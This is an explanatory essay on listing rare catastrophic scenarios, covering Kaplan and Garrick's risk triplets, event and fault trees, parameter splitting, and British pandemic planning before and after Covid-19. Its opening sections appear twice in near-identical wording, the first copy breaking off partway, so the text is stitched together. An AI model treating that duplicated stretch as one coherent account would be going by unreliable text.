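# Listing rare catastrophic scenarios: parameters, combinations, and illustrative versus exhaustive taxonomies

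## What a risk scenario is and what a complete list would require

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would cause. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power plants and spacecraft, and researchers now also apply it to nuclear war and advanced AI. The work usually starts with a list of scenarios. Each scenario describes a course of events that leads from a cause to a harm. The list matters much more for catastrophes that have happened rarely or never than for everyday accidents, where a rough list is often enough.

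A list of accidents at a nuclear power plant might include the entry "pipe break". In a water-cooled reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the uranium fuel. If a pipe breaks, some of that water boils into steam and escapes, and the fuel can melt unless emergency pumps supply more water fairly quickly. But the entry covers very different accidents, from a modest crack in a side pipe to a clean break through the largest pipe in the plant. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* therefore requires a plant's operator to calculate how the emergency cooling would perform in accidents of "different sizes, locations, and other properties", covering enough of them to be confident that the worst are included.

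Pipe breaks differ in more than the size of the hole. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked a panel of experts how often pipes break and published the answers in 2008 in *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process*. The report gives estimates for six size categories, with separate figures for two reactor designs and three periods of operation. Most of the panel also thought that a small pipe is more likely to break completely than a large pipe is to develop a hole of the same size. So two breaks that lose water equally fast can differ in likelihood.

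"Pipe break" is a scenario class, a set of scenarios under one name. Its members differ in parameters such as the size of the hole, the pipe it is in and the age of the plant. Giving the parameters values or ranges picks out a sub-scenario, such as "a complete break of a six-inch pipe in a plant forty years old". Even that describes only how a scenario begins. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) say in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a well-formed scenario should specify the initiating hazard, the conditions it needs, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard might hold or fail, and the final harm. "Pipe break" specifies only the initiating hazard.

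### Risk as a set of triplets

The usual account of what such a list is for comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, two consultants who worked on nuclear risk, argued that a person who asks about a risk is really asking three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for a single scenario form a triplet (s, p, x): a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is then the whole set of triplets,

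R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where N is the number of scenarios on the list. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) keeps the three questions and adds a fourth, the period in which the events might happen. Without it a probability of 1 in 1,000 could mean almost anything.

Here is a small set of triplets for pipe breaks at an imaginary plant. All the numbers are invented.

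| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage ($ million) | Probability per year of at least this damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small break, emergency cooling works | 0.01 | 1 | 0.011111 |
| Medium break, emergency cooling works | 0.001 | 20 | 0.001111 |
| Large break, emergency cooling works | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.000111 |
| Break, cooling fails, containment building holds at first | 0.00001 | 1,500 | 0.000011 |
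| Break, cooling fails, containment building fails early | 0.000001 | 20,000 | 0.000001 |

The rows are ordered from least to most damage. Each entry in the last column is that row's probability plus the probabilities of all the rows beneath it. The sum makes sense only if no accident belongs to two rows, as Kaplan and Garrick require, and if the plant has at most one such accident in a year.

Plotting the last column against the damage gives a descending staircase called the damage curve, which Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. For any damage between $20 million and $100 million, the chance of suffering at least that much is 0.000111 a year, because only the last three rows have damage that large. Just above $100 million, the chance drops to 0.000011 a year.

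They wanted the whole curve because a single number leaves out too much. People often define risk as probability times consequence. By that measure, the medium break (0.001 × $20 million) and the worst accident in the table (0.000001 × $20 billion) both cost an average of $20,000 a year, even though the worst accident could ruin a region and the medium break would only mean a repair bill. Adding up all five rows gives an average loss of $75,000 a year, which doesn't show that the plant might do $20 billion of damage.

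Kaplan and Garrick then noted that the entries they had been calling scenarios are really categories of scenarios, and much of the later difficulty comes from this. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, so the staircase approximates a smooth curve, and broader categories make the approximation rougher. Suppose 60% of the medium breaks in the table do $10 million of damage and 40% do $35 million. The average is still $20 million, so the original row was not wrong. But the probability of at least $30 million in damage is now 0.000511 a year instead of 0.000111, more than four times as high. The shorter list would have badly understated the risk for anyone who cared about that threshold.

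The best-known curves of this kind come from NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), for which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a three-year effort to calculate the accident risks of American nuclear plants. For one plant in one year, his team put the chance of an accident killing ten or more people at about 1 in 3 million. For a hundred or more deaths the figure was 1 in 10 million, and for a thousand or more, 1 in 100 million. (These are deaths soon after the accident; later cancers are extra.)

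### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team built its list with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one initial failure and works forward, with a fork wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the forks is a scenario. In the imaginary plant, a pipe of some size breaks with a probability of about 0.011 a year. The emergency cooling then either works, which leaves the owners with a repair bill, or fails, and the fuel melts. After a melt, the containment building either holds for a while or fails early. If the cooling fails in one break out of 1,000, and the building fails early in one melt out of ten, multiplying along the paths gives the last two rows of the table: roughly 0.00001 a year for a melt where the building holds for a while, and 0.000001 for one where it fails early.

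The 1 in 1,000 comes from a fault tree. The analyst works backward from an unwanted event, here "emergency cooling fails", to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Cooling fails if pump A fails AND pump B fails, OR if the valve sticks. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the valve has a 9 in 10,000 chance of sticking, the total is 0.0001 + 0.0009, or 1 in 1,000. Fault trees show relationships among events, while event trees show sequences, though people sometimes treat the two diagrams as equivalent, according to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984).

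The method is useful because it lets engineers estimate how likely the whole cooling system is to fail, even if no such failure has been recorded. Pumps and valves fail often enough in ordinary use that engineers keep records of these failures, and they use the tree to combine those records into an estimate for the whole system.

The multiplication assumes that the two pumps fail independently, which may be wrong. If shared causes, such as a flood, disable both pumps once in every 200 calls, the chance of losing the cooling rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.006. A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed Rasmussen's work for the NRC. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) judged the method sound but Rasmussen's treatment of common-cause failures inadequate. They could not tell whether the study's probability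 for a core melt was too high or too low, but they were sure that its margins of error were too narrow.

### The objection from infinite scenarios

Another criticism of the Reactor Safety Study applies to any list of scenarios. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it, there are infinitely many possible scenarios and every analysis lists finitely many, so every analysis is incomplete. The critic is worried about the scenarios nobody thought of, and analyzing the listed ones more carefully would not remove that worry.

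Kaplan and Garrick accepted that a risk analysis is finite, but they rejected the conclusion some people drew from this, that society should not build reactors. Whatever society does instead will also carry risks, and an analysis of those risks will be just as finite. Because the limitation applies to every option, it is not by itself a reason to reject any one of them.

I would not want to lean on this reply for more than it proves; incompleteness on every side does not mean equal incompleteness.

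## What a risk scenario is and what a complete list would require

Risk analysis is the study of what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm would follow. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power plants and spacecraft, and researchers now also apply it to nuclear war and advanced AI. It usually starts with a list of scenarios, each describing a course of events that leads from a cause to a harm. A rough list is often enough for everyday accidents, but the list matters much more for catastrophes that have happened rarely or never.

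A list of accidents at a nuclear power plant might include the entry "pipe break". In a water-cooled reactor, water under high pressure carries heat away from the uranium fuel. If a pipe breaks, some of that water turns to steam and escapes, and the fuel can melt unless emergency pumps supply more water fairly quickly. But the entry covers very different accidents, from a modest crack in a side pipe to a clean break through the largest pipe in the plant. The US Code of Federal Regulations' *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* therefore requires calculations of emergency cooling to cover accidents of "different sizes, locations, and other properties", and enough of them to give confidence that the worst is included.

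Pipe breaks differ in more than the size of the hole. In 2008, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published a panel of experts' estimates of how often pipes break. *Estimating Loss-of-Coolant Accident (LOCA) Frequencies Through the Elicitation Process* sorts breaks into six size categories and gives separate estimates for two reactor designs and three periods of operation. Most of the panel also thought that a small pipe is more likely to break completely than a large pipe is to develop a hole of the same size.

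"Pipe break" is thus a scenario class, a set of scenarios under one name. The features on which its members differ, such as the size of the hole, the pipe it is in and the age of the plant, are parameters. Giving the parameters values or ranges defines a sub-scenario, such as "a complete break of a six-inch pipe in a plant forty years old". Even that is incomplete. "Pipe break" names only the initiating hazard, and *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) says a well-formed scenario should also name the conditions the hazard needs, the events that follow in causal order, the points where a safeguard might hold or fail, and the final harm.

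### Risk as a set of triplets

A widely used account of what such a list is for comes from Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They argued that a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? The answers for a single scenario form a triplet (s, p, x): a description s, a probability p and a measure of damage x. The risk is then the whole set of triplets,

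R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N,

where N is the number of scenarios on the list. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) keeps the three questions and adds a fourth, the period in which the events might happen. Without it a probability of 1 in 1,000 could mean almost anything.

Here is a small set of triplets for pipe breaks at an imaginary plant. All the numbers are invented.

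| Scenario | Probability per year | Damage ($ million) | Probability per year of at least this damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small break, emergency cooling works | 0.01 | 1 | 0.011111 |
| Medium break, emergency cooling works | 0.001 | 20 | 0.001111 |
| Large break, emergency cooling works | 0.0001 | 100 | 0.000111 |
| Break, cooling fails, containment building holds at first | 0.00001 | 1,500 | 0.000011 |
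| Break, cooling fails, containment building fails early | 0.000001 | 20,000 | 0.000001 |

The rows are ordered from least to most damage. Each entry in the last column is the sum of that row's probability and the probabilities of all the rows below it. The sum makes sense only if no accident belongs to two rows, which Kaplan and Garrick require of their categories, and if the plant has at most one such accident in a year.

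Plotting the last column against the damage gives the damage curve, which Kaplan and Garrick called the risk curve. It descends in steps. For example, the chance of at least $50 million in damage is 0.000111 a year, because only the last three rows have damage that large. Just past $100 million, the chance drops to 0.000011.

They wanted the whole curve because a single number leaves out how large a loss could be. People often define risk as probability times consequence. By that measure, the medium break and the worst accident in the table each cost an average of $20,000 a year (0.001 × $20 million and 0.000001 × $20 billion). Yet a medium break means a repair bill, while $20 billion of damage could ruin a region. Adding up all five rows gives an average loss of $75,000 a year, and that figure alone doesn't show that the plant could cause damage on that scale.

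Kaplan and Garrick then noted that the entries they had been calling scenarios are really categories of scenarios, and much of the later difficulty comes from this. "Pipe break" covers breaks of many kinds and sizes, each with slightly different damage, so the staircase only approximates a smooth curve. The broader the categories, the rougher the approximation. Suppose 60% of the medium breaks in the table do $10 million of damage and 40% do $35 million. The average is still $20 million, so the original row was correct on average. But the probability of at least $30 million in damage is now 0.000511 a year, more than four times the 0.000111 given by the shorter list.

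Probably the best-known curves of this kind come from NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), for which Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology led a three-year effort to estimate the accident risks of American nuclear plants. For one plant in one year, his team put the chance of an accident killing ten or more people at about 1 in 3 million. For a hundred or more deaths the figure was 1 in 10 million, and for a thousand or more, 1 in 100 million. (These are deaths soon after the accident; later cancers are extra.)

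### Event trees and fault trees

Rasmussen's team built its list with two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from one initial failure and works forward, with a fork wherever a safety system could work or fail. Each path through the forks is a scenario. In the imaginary plant, a pipe of some size breaks with a probability of about 0.011 a year. At the first fork, the emergency cooling either works, leaving the owners with a repair bill, or fails, and the fuel melts. At the next fork, after a melt, the containment building either holds for a while or fails early. If the cooling fails in one break out of 1,000 and the building fails early in one melt out of ten, multiplying along the paths gives the last two rows of the table: roughly 0.00001 a year for a melt in which the building holds for a while, and 0.000001 for one in which it fails early.

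The 1 in 1,000 would come from a fault tree. The analyst starts with an unwanted event, here "emergency cooling fails", and works backward to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it, joining them with AND and OR. Suppose the plant has two pumps, either of which is enough, and both draw water through one valve. Cooling fails if pump A fails AND pump B fails, OR if the valve sticks. If each pump has a 1 in 100 chance of failing and the valve has a 9 in 10,000 chance, the total is 0.0001 + 0.0009, or 1 in 1,000. Fault trees lay out relationships among events and event trees lay out sequences, but people sometimes treat the two diagrams as equivalent, according to *Fault Trees vs. Event Trees in Reliability Analysis* (1984).

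The method is useful because engineers can estimate how likely the whole cooling system is to fail even if nobody has seen that happen. They use the tree to calculate the estimate from records of pump and valve failures, which happen often enough in ordinary use for engineers to keep such records.

The multiplication is valid only if the two pumps fail independently. If shared causes, such as a flood, disable both pumps once in every 200 calls, the chance of losing the cooling rises from 0.001 to nearly 0.006. A panel led by the physicist Harold Lewis reviewed Rasmussen's work for the NRC and judged the method sound but the treatment of common-cause failures inadequate (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The panel could not tell whether the study's probability for a core melt was too high or too low, but it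 was certain that the margins of error were too narrow.

### The objection from infinite scenarios

Another criticism of the Reactor Safety Study applies to any list of scenarios. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase it roughly as follows: there are infinitely many possible scenarios, and every analysis lists finitely many, so every analysis is incomplete. The criticism is only about the scenarios nobody thought of, so analyzing the listed ones more carefully can't answer it.

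Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about risk analysis but rejected the implied conclusion that society should not build reactors. Any alternative will carry risks too, and any analysis of those risks will also be finite. Because the limitation applies to every option, it is not by itself a reason against any one of them.

This reply is correct, but it does not show that the omissions are equally large for every option. People have seen most of the ways a technology can fail once it has run for a century, but not when it is new, so a critic could accept the reply and still prefer the older technology. Kaplan and Garrick also proposed adding an "other" category for every scenario not on the list, which at least requires the analyst to assign a number to what was left out.

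The word "infinite" also refers to two problems here. A hole in a pipe can have any of infinitely many sizes, but this is fairly harmless because a few ranges, from the smallest crack to a full rupture, cover them all. Kinds of cause are harder to handle, because nobody can list every way an accident might start and divide them into ranges. A list that includes every size of break may still omit the event that matters.

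A strictly complete list would need entries that do not overlap, ranges that cover every value of every parameter, and a guarantee that no kind of cause is missing. Lewis and colleagues thought it "conceptually impossible" for event trees and fault trees to be complete in a mathematical sense. They asked instead for reasonable assurance that the analysts had left out only small contributions, and they counted a contribution as significant if it changed the overall risk by a factor of two or more. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, Kaplan (1997) defined risk as the "complete set" of triplets, then explained that he meant all the possible scenarios or "at least all the important ones". The NRC conceded in the study itself that it could not prove it had considered every accident sequence that contributes to the risk, but thought it unlikely that it had missed one big enough to change the total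 much.

The weaker standard seems to be the only usable one, but it is hard to verify. Analysts can estimate the risk from the scenarios they dropped and check that the total is small, but they can't do this for scenarios they never thought of.

Taxonomies, the classifications that people use to organise scenarios, can have either the strict or the weak ambition. An exhaustive taxonomy is meant to include a place for every possible scenario, while an illustrative one is meant only to give examples of important kinds. Published scenarios of AI risk are so far closer to the illustrative sort. Touzet and colleagues found that these scenarios tend to concentrate on one domain, such as cyberattacks or biological threats, and usually leave out part of the chain from hazard to harm.

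### Why rarity makes the list matter more

An incomplete list of scenarios matters little for common accidents. Motor vehicles killed 55,791 people in the United States in 1969, which the NRC converted into a yearly risk of about 1 in 4,000 for each person. That calculation doesn't require a list of the ways cars crash, because the death count includes even kinds of crashes that nobody has described.

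There was no such count for reactors. When Rasmussen's team wrote, American commercial plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a core melt, so the risks had to be "estimated, rather than measured", as the NRC put it. The team estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. At that rate, the chance of 200 reactor-years without a melt is 99%. At 1 in 500, a rate forty times higher, it is still 67%. The operating record was therefore weak evidence for choosing between the two rates, and the estimate had to come from the list. An accident missing from the list adds nothing to the estimated total, whereas a count of past deaths would have included it automatically.

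The physicist Frank von Hippel, a member of the review panel, pressed this point in dissent. Lewis and colleagues recorded his doubt that anyone could apply the method to something as complex as a nuclear plant and be highly confident that the chance of a core melt is well below the limit set by experience.

Kaplan and Garrick also explained what a probability means for an event that may happen once or never. They distinguished frequency, which is the result of repeated trials, real or imagined, from probability, which is a degree of confidence. To give confidence a scale, they imagined a basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. A person who is as sure of an event as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower gives that event a probability of 0.632. A unique event can therefore have a meaningful probability, though the number may still be hard to find.

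Estimating how often pipes break can be hard even with decades of operating experience. NRC reported that the experts in the 2008 exercise broadly agreed about what makes pipes fail, but their estimates varied much more, and the group's combined estimate depended heavily on how the staff averaged them. If one expert says 1 in 1,000 and another says 1 in 100,000, the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000 and the ordinary mean is about 1 in 2,000. NRC declined to recommend one set of figures for every use. Its staff re-examined the results in 2024, and NRC still considers them adequate.

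The direct evidence on nuclear war is the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Analysts supplement this with near misses, data from related systems, models, exercises and expert opinion, but the National Academies committee still found large uncertainties. Touzet and colleagues describe a similar shortage of evidence for AI, with little historical data and no practical way to test systems in conditions close to the real world. Experts therefore have to estimate the steps of a scenario one by one, which they can do only after someone has identified the scenario.

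## Why one named risk must be split by its parameters

An expert asked for the probability of "a pandemic" has to guess which pandemics count. The term covers both the swine flu of 2009, which was fairly mild, and a pandemic of a new virus that kills one in forty of the people it makes ill. A pandemic of any kind next year is far more likely than one that deadly, so a single probability can't describe both.

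Risk estimates can easily pair the probability of a whole class of events with the harm of its worst members. The *Module 1 report* of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19 (Hallett, 2024) quotes a briefing note that Matt Hancock received on becoming health secretary in 2018. Officials put the likelihood of an influenza pandemic at 3% a year, because there had been three in the 20th century, and the impact of a "reasonable worst case scenario" at 750,000 deaths. Both figures are defensible, but the 3% covers every influenza pandemic, including those of 1957 and 1968, which were much milder than the worst case. Multiplying the two figures gives an average of 22,500 deaths a year. If only one pandemic in ten were as severe as the worst case (an invented figure), the severe ones would account for an average of 2,250 deaths a year.

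The right response also varies within the class. A health department told only to prepare for a "pandemic" would not know whether to buy masks, which do little against a disease that mosquitoes carry, or mosquito nets, which do nothing against influenza.

### Choosing parameters and cutting their ranges

To split a class, an analyst first lists the features on which its members differ and keeps those that change the harm or the response. For pandemics, one such feature is clearly the route of transmission. In the public risk register's entry *Pandemic*, the Cabinet Office distinguishes five routes: respiratory, blood and sexual, touch, food and water, and carriers such as mosquitoes. Another is when people become infectious. If they feel ill first, isolating the sick may be enough, but if they spread the disease while feeling well, someone has to find their contacts. The analyst could drop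 the name of the virus if it made no difference beyond the other parameters, but it usually does, since a stockpile of influenza drugs is of little use against anything else.

Next, the analyst drops any parameter that the others determine. The number of deaths, for example, is the population times the share who fall ill (the attack rate) times the share of those who die (the case fatality ratio). British planners assumed 30 million people ill and 750,000 dead in 2016, and 32.8 million ill and 820,000 dead in 2019. Both times they assumed that half the population would fall ill and 2.5% of those would die, so the worst case grew by 70,000 deaths only because the population figure was larger. Listing deaths as a separate parameter would have added no information and could have contradicted the other parameters.

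This only works if the analyst knows how the parameters are related. In the 2016 national risk assessment, later made public as evidence to the inquiry, the Cabinet Office (2024) noted no known link between how easily an influenza virus spreads and how severe it is. A new virus could therefore be both highly transmissible and severe, and a pandemic could be much worse than the planners' worst case. If the planners had assumed that deadly viruses spread poorly, they could have dropped one parameter, but they would also have left out the most dangerous combination.

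Each remaining parameter needs a range, from the lowest plausible value to the highest. Past events are the usual guide, though a short record tends to give a narrow range. The analyst then divides the range into values, preferably at points where the outcome or the response changes. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of *Human, Animal and Plant Disease* (2024), a chapter of the British government's 2022 risk assessment, includes a scenario in which the country contains a new disease. It involves up to 2,000 cases and up to 200,000 contacts to trace, or about 100 per case. If 200,000 contacts were the most that tracing staff could handle, 2,000 cases would be a sensible place to divide the range. Outbreaks of 500 and 1,500 cases could then share a value, but an outbreak of 15,000 would need a different one.

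Here is one way to split pandemics. The cuts are only for illustration.

| Parameter | Values | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Route of transmission | Respiratory; blood or sexual; touch; food or water; mosquitoes and other carriers | Which protective measures work |
| When people become infectious | Before symptoms; with or after symptoms | Whether isolating the sick is enough |
| Number who fall ill | Few enough to trace; too many to trace; a large share of the population | Whether containment is possible, and how many workers are absent |
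| Case fatality ratio | Below 0.1%; 0.1% to 2.5%; above 2.5% | Deaths, and how much disruption is worth accepting to prevent them |

These four rows already allow 90 combinations, and every further split adds more. Splitting a risk too finely can also make it impossible to assess fully. A Cabinet Office guide to the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), gives several reasons for leaving a proposed risk out of the national assessment, including a description so specific that parts of the assessment become impossible. It is reasonable to stop splitting when one estimate and one plan would do for everything inside a sub-scenario.

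### Scenario sets as partitions

Two competent analysts can follow this procedure and produce different lists. One might divide pipe breaks by size and another by cause. Kaplan, Haimes and Garrick (2001), in *Fitting Hierarchical Holographic Modeling into the Theory of Scenario Structuring*, noted that different methods of finding scenarios can produce different sets for the same problem. (In hierarchical holographic modeling, one such method developed by Haimes, analysts describe a system from several overlapping points of view and look for what could go wrong in each.) They did not think this mattered much in practice, but it was awkward for Kaplan and Garrick's definition of risk as a set of triplets, which makes the list of scenarios part of the risk, so that two analysts with different lists have found two different risks at the same plant.

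Their solution was to take the particular list out of the definition. There is a "true" set of scenarios that belongs to the problem, whatever method the analyst uses, and each list approximates it. In symbols, let S be the space of all the courses that events could take, with the true risk

R = {(s_α, p_α, x_α)}, α ∈ A,

where the index set A may be infinite. The analyst divides S into a finite number of pieces S₁, S₂, …, S_N. They form a partition if no two pieces overlap and together they cover the whole space:

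Sᵢ ∩ Sⱼ = ∅ for i ≠ j, and S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_N = S.

The approximate risk is then {(Sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, where pᵢ is the probability that events fall in Sᵢ and xᵢ is a damage figure chosen to represent that piece. Grouping adds no error to the probabilities, because pᵢ is the total for everything in the piece. But it hides differences in damage, as with the medium pipe breaks that averaged $20 million but sometimes cost $35 million.

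Partitioning the same space in two ways also lets the analyst check for mistakes. The imaginary plant had a probability of about 0.011 a year for breaks of all sizes. If the analyst also divides the same breaks by cause, into corrosion, earthquakes, faulty welds and all other causes, those probabilities must add up to about 0.011 too. If they add up to 0.015, at least one list has a mistake.

The true set remains unattainable. The refinement explains how two different lists can both describe the same risk, but it gives no way to tell how good either description is. A list is a partition only if it covers the whole space, and the British list of disease scenarios did not.

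### British planning before Covid-19

From 2005 until just before Covid-19, the British government ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk. The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, a unit of the Cabinet Office, compiled the classified risk assessments behind this ranking. The department responsible for each risk wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst version officials consider plausible after excluding very unlikely extremes. This scenario is a planning assumption, and the most likely version of the event is usually milder.

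There were only two such scenarios for human infectious disease. The Department of Health wrote one for pandemic influenza and one for an "emerging infectious disease", meaning a new or newly recognised disease other than influenza. Hallett compared the figures from three assessments:

| Assessment | Pandemic influenza: deaths | Pandemic influenza: casualties | Emerging disease: deaths | Emerging disease: casualties |
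|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 50% of the population | 200 | 2,000 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 50% (30 million) | 101 to 1,000 | 2,000 to 10,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 50% (32.8 million) | 200 | 2,000 |

Nothing in the table lies between 1,000 deaths and 750,000. Covid-19 killed more than 200,000 people in Britain.

The death toll was therefore within the range that planners had considered for influenza. Just two of the parameters, the kind of disease (influenza or something else) and its scale (a contained outbreak or a pandemic), give four combinations. The planners had written scenarios for an influenza pandemic and for a contained outbreak of another disease, but not for a pandemic of another disease, such as Covid-19. A planner who looked only at the size of the disaster might have missed this gap and thought the country was covered.

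The influenza scenario was narrower than officials' label for it, "influenza-type disease", which might seem to include other respiratory infections. The 2014 text, in another document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), based its worst case on past influenza pandemics. The 2019 text, the Inquiry's copy of *Influenza-type Disease Pandemic* (2024), defined the event as the emergence of a new influenza A virus.

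The emerging-disease scenario had a different weakness. Its figures came from severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a coronavirus that infected just over 8,000 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003 before health authorities contained it. In 2013 an expert committee had advised that a new disease of this kind was likely, but that nobody could yet estimate its likelihood or impact any further. Hallett calls it a significant error to have based the scenario only on SARS after that warning. In 2016 the Cabinet Office had high confidence in its influenza assessment and low confidence in its emerging-disease assessment, yet it judged that an emerging disease was unlikely to spread in a sustained way in Britain. Low confidence is normally a reason to widen a range, but the planners took the upper end from one outbreak that had gone comparatively well.

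Covid-19 did not spread the way that scenario assumed. The 2019 planners expected basic contact tracing to bring an emerging disease under control. People with SARS were mostly infectious once they were visibly ill, so tracers had a good chance of reaching their contacts in time. Covid-19 often spread from people who had no symptoms yet. Spread before symptoms hardly mattered in the influenza plan, because the planners expected everyone to be exposed anyway, but it determined whether the plan for an emerging disease could work.

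The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. For influenza, the planners assumed that countermeasures would fail. The 2011 national pandemic strategy was based on the view that Britain would almost certainly be unable to contain a new virus, and its aim was to "cope with" 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in as little as 15 weeks. For emerging diseases, the planners assumed that tracing would succeed. Neither scenario covered a pandemic that a government tries to suppress by measures such as school closures and stay-at-home orders, so nobody had assessed in advance what such measures might cost. A government board later noted that Britain's output fell by 25% between February and April 2020, partly because of the lockdown.

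Hancock told the inquiry that assuming containment would fail was a much bigger mistake than planning for the wrong virus. He has a point, since a coronavirus plan that also assumed mass infection would have left the country without large-scale testing and tracing too. But the two mistakes are hard to separate, because a planner who thinks only about influenza has more reason to expect containment to fail. Influenza usually passes between people faster than Covid-19 did at first, which leaves less time for tracing.

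Listing a risk did not guarantee a plan for it, either. The risk assessments from 2008 to 2019 repeatedly stated that the health department had a national contingency plan for SARS. When Hallett asked for it, she received only interim documents from two public health agencies, not a UK-wide plan for SARS or any similar disease. She was not convinced that a national plan had ever existed.

### Why the planners used a single scenario

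The planners used this method partly to make risks comparable. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the Cabinet Office guide, using a reasonable worst case for every risk prevents officials from comparing the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The guide also tells departments to offer generic scenarios and avoid several with very similar consequences. An influenza pandemic and a coronavirus pandemic would both fill hospitals and keep people off work, so a planner concerned with those consequences could reasonably think one scenario was enough.

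Katharine Hammond, who ran the secretariat from 2016 to 2020, told Hallett that nobody could reasonably plan for everything. She said the system was meant to identify the capabilities the country needed and adapt them quickly when something happened, and that the secretariat "did not realistically have the capacity" for the work that several pandemic scenarios would have required. The 2011 strategy, whose defenders used the slogan "ready for flu, ready for anything", also relied on adaptation.

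The planners could also point to expert opinion, since advisers across the Western world regarded influenza as the greatest large-scale threat to health. Hallett agrees that it was and still is. She considers it rational to have had an influenza scenario and a SARS scenario, but objects that the planners had nothing else at pandemic scale. She rejects some witnesses' description of Covid-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable foresight, because SARS and the related Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) had already shown that new coronaviruses could infect people and kill many of them.

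Hammond is right that a government can't write a plan for every combination in a table like the one above. But her argument is a weaker defence of leaving out a third scenario, for a respiratory disease other than influenza at pandemic scale, which would have been a modest addition to the two that officials already maintained. The missing scenario is easier to pick in hindsight, and someone in 2015 might have chosen a mosquito-borne disease instead. Still, a new coronavirus was a plausible candidate by then.

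The argument that plans can be adapted also depends on the plans containing relevant measures. Hospital plans for influenza could be useful in another pandemic, but an influenza plan that made little use of contact tracing could not provide a tracing system. Britain had tracing systems for small outbreaks of dangerous diseases, and Hallett argues that officials could have designed them to expand if they had considered those diseases and influenza together. The government virtually abandoned the 2011 strategy when Covid-19 arrived.

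Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed with Hammond that specific plans for every eventuality were impossible, and favoured capabilities that are useful in many emergencies. He also supported using more than one scenario. These views are compatible, because a few different scenarios can show which capabilities a government lacks without each needing its own plan. A planner who tests the same tracing system against SARS and then against a disease that spreads before symptoms appear will find that the second disease requires a faster and much larger system.

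### The British method in 2026

In 2021 the Royal Academy of Engineering, which had reviewed the method for the government, recommended using a range of scenarios for each risk. In July 2024 Hallett similarly recommended that the governments of the United Kingdom stop relying on single reasonable worst cases and assess scenarios that represent "the range of each kind of risk". She also recommended that they consider how to prevent an emergency and how several emergencies might combine.

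By then the government had rewritten its pandemic scenario. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's copy of the 2022 chapter describes a pandemic that is no longer tied to one disease. As before, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, which now comes to about 840,000 deaths. Officials added variations for a new enterovirus, a new coronavirus and a new sexually transmitted infection, but gave none of them an attack rate or a fatality ratio.

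The generic scenario broadens the description of the risk rather than splitting it. Because it fixes no route of transmission, it covers more diseases but is less help in choosing between masks and mosquito nets. In the same chapter, officials split animal diseases into four scenarios, including foot and mouth disease and avian influenza, because different animal pathogens have different consequences and need different plans. The same reasoning applies to human diseases.

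In the 2025 entry of the register's public version, the Cabinet Office based the worst case on a "respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", which both fixes the route and leaves it open. Further down, officials described the scenario as based on an influenza-like illness. They explained that experts consider a respiratory pathogen the most likely cause of the next pandemic, and that the government also prepares for the other routes.

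In July 2025 the UK government (2025) said it would begin reviewing the method late that year to see how to make variations and additional scenarios more prominent. It had also started work with the Royal Academy of Engineering on a trial of a different approach, in which officials would compare the country's capabilities with a broader range of scenarios. The health department was finishing a response plan for respiratory diseases and intended to then adapt it to other routes of transmission. Those later plans would still be adapted from one case, although respiratory disease is a much broader starting point than influenza.

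The current register came out on 14 July 2026 alongside a progress report, the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), in which officials still set out one reasonable worst case for each risk. They said they had learned from the use of influenza as the pandemic scenario before Covid-19 and now included all five routes of transmission. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) lists 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. It gives a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, or "disease X", a likelihood of 5% to 25% over five years. In this scenario, up to half the population has symptoms, though the true share could be higher or lower.

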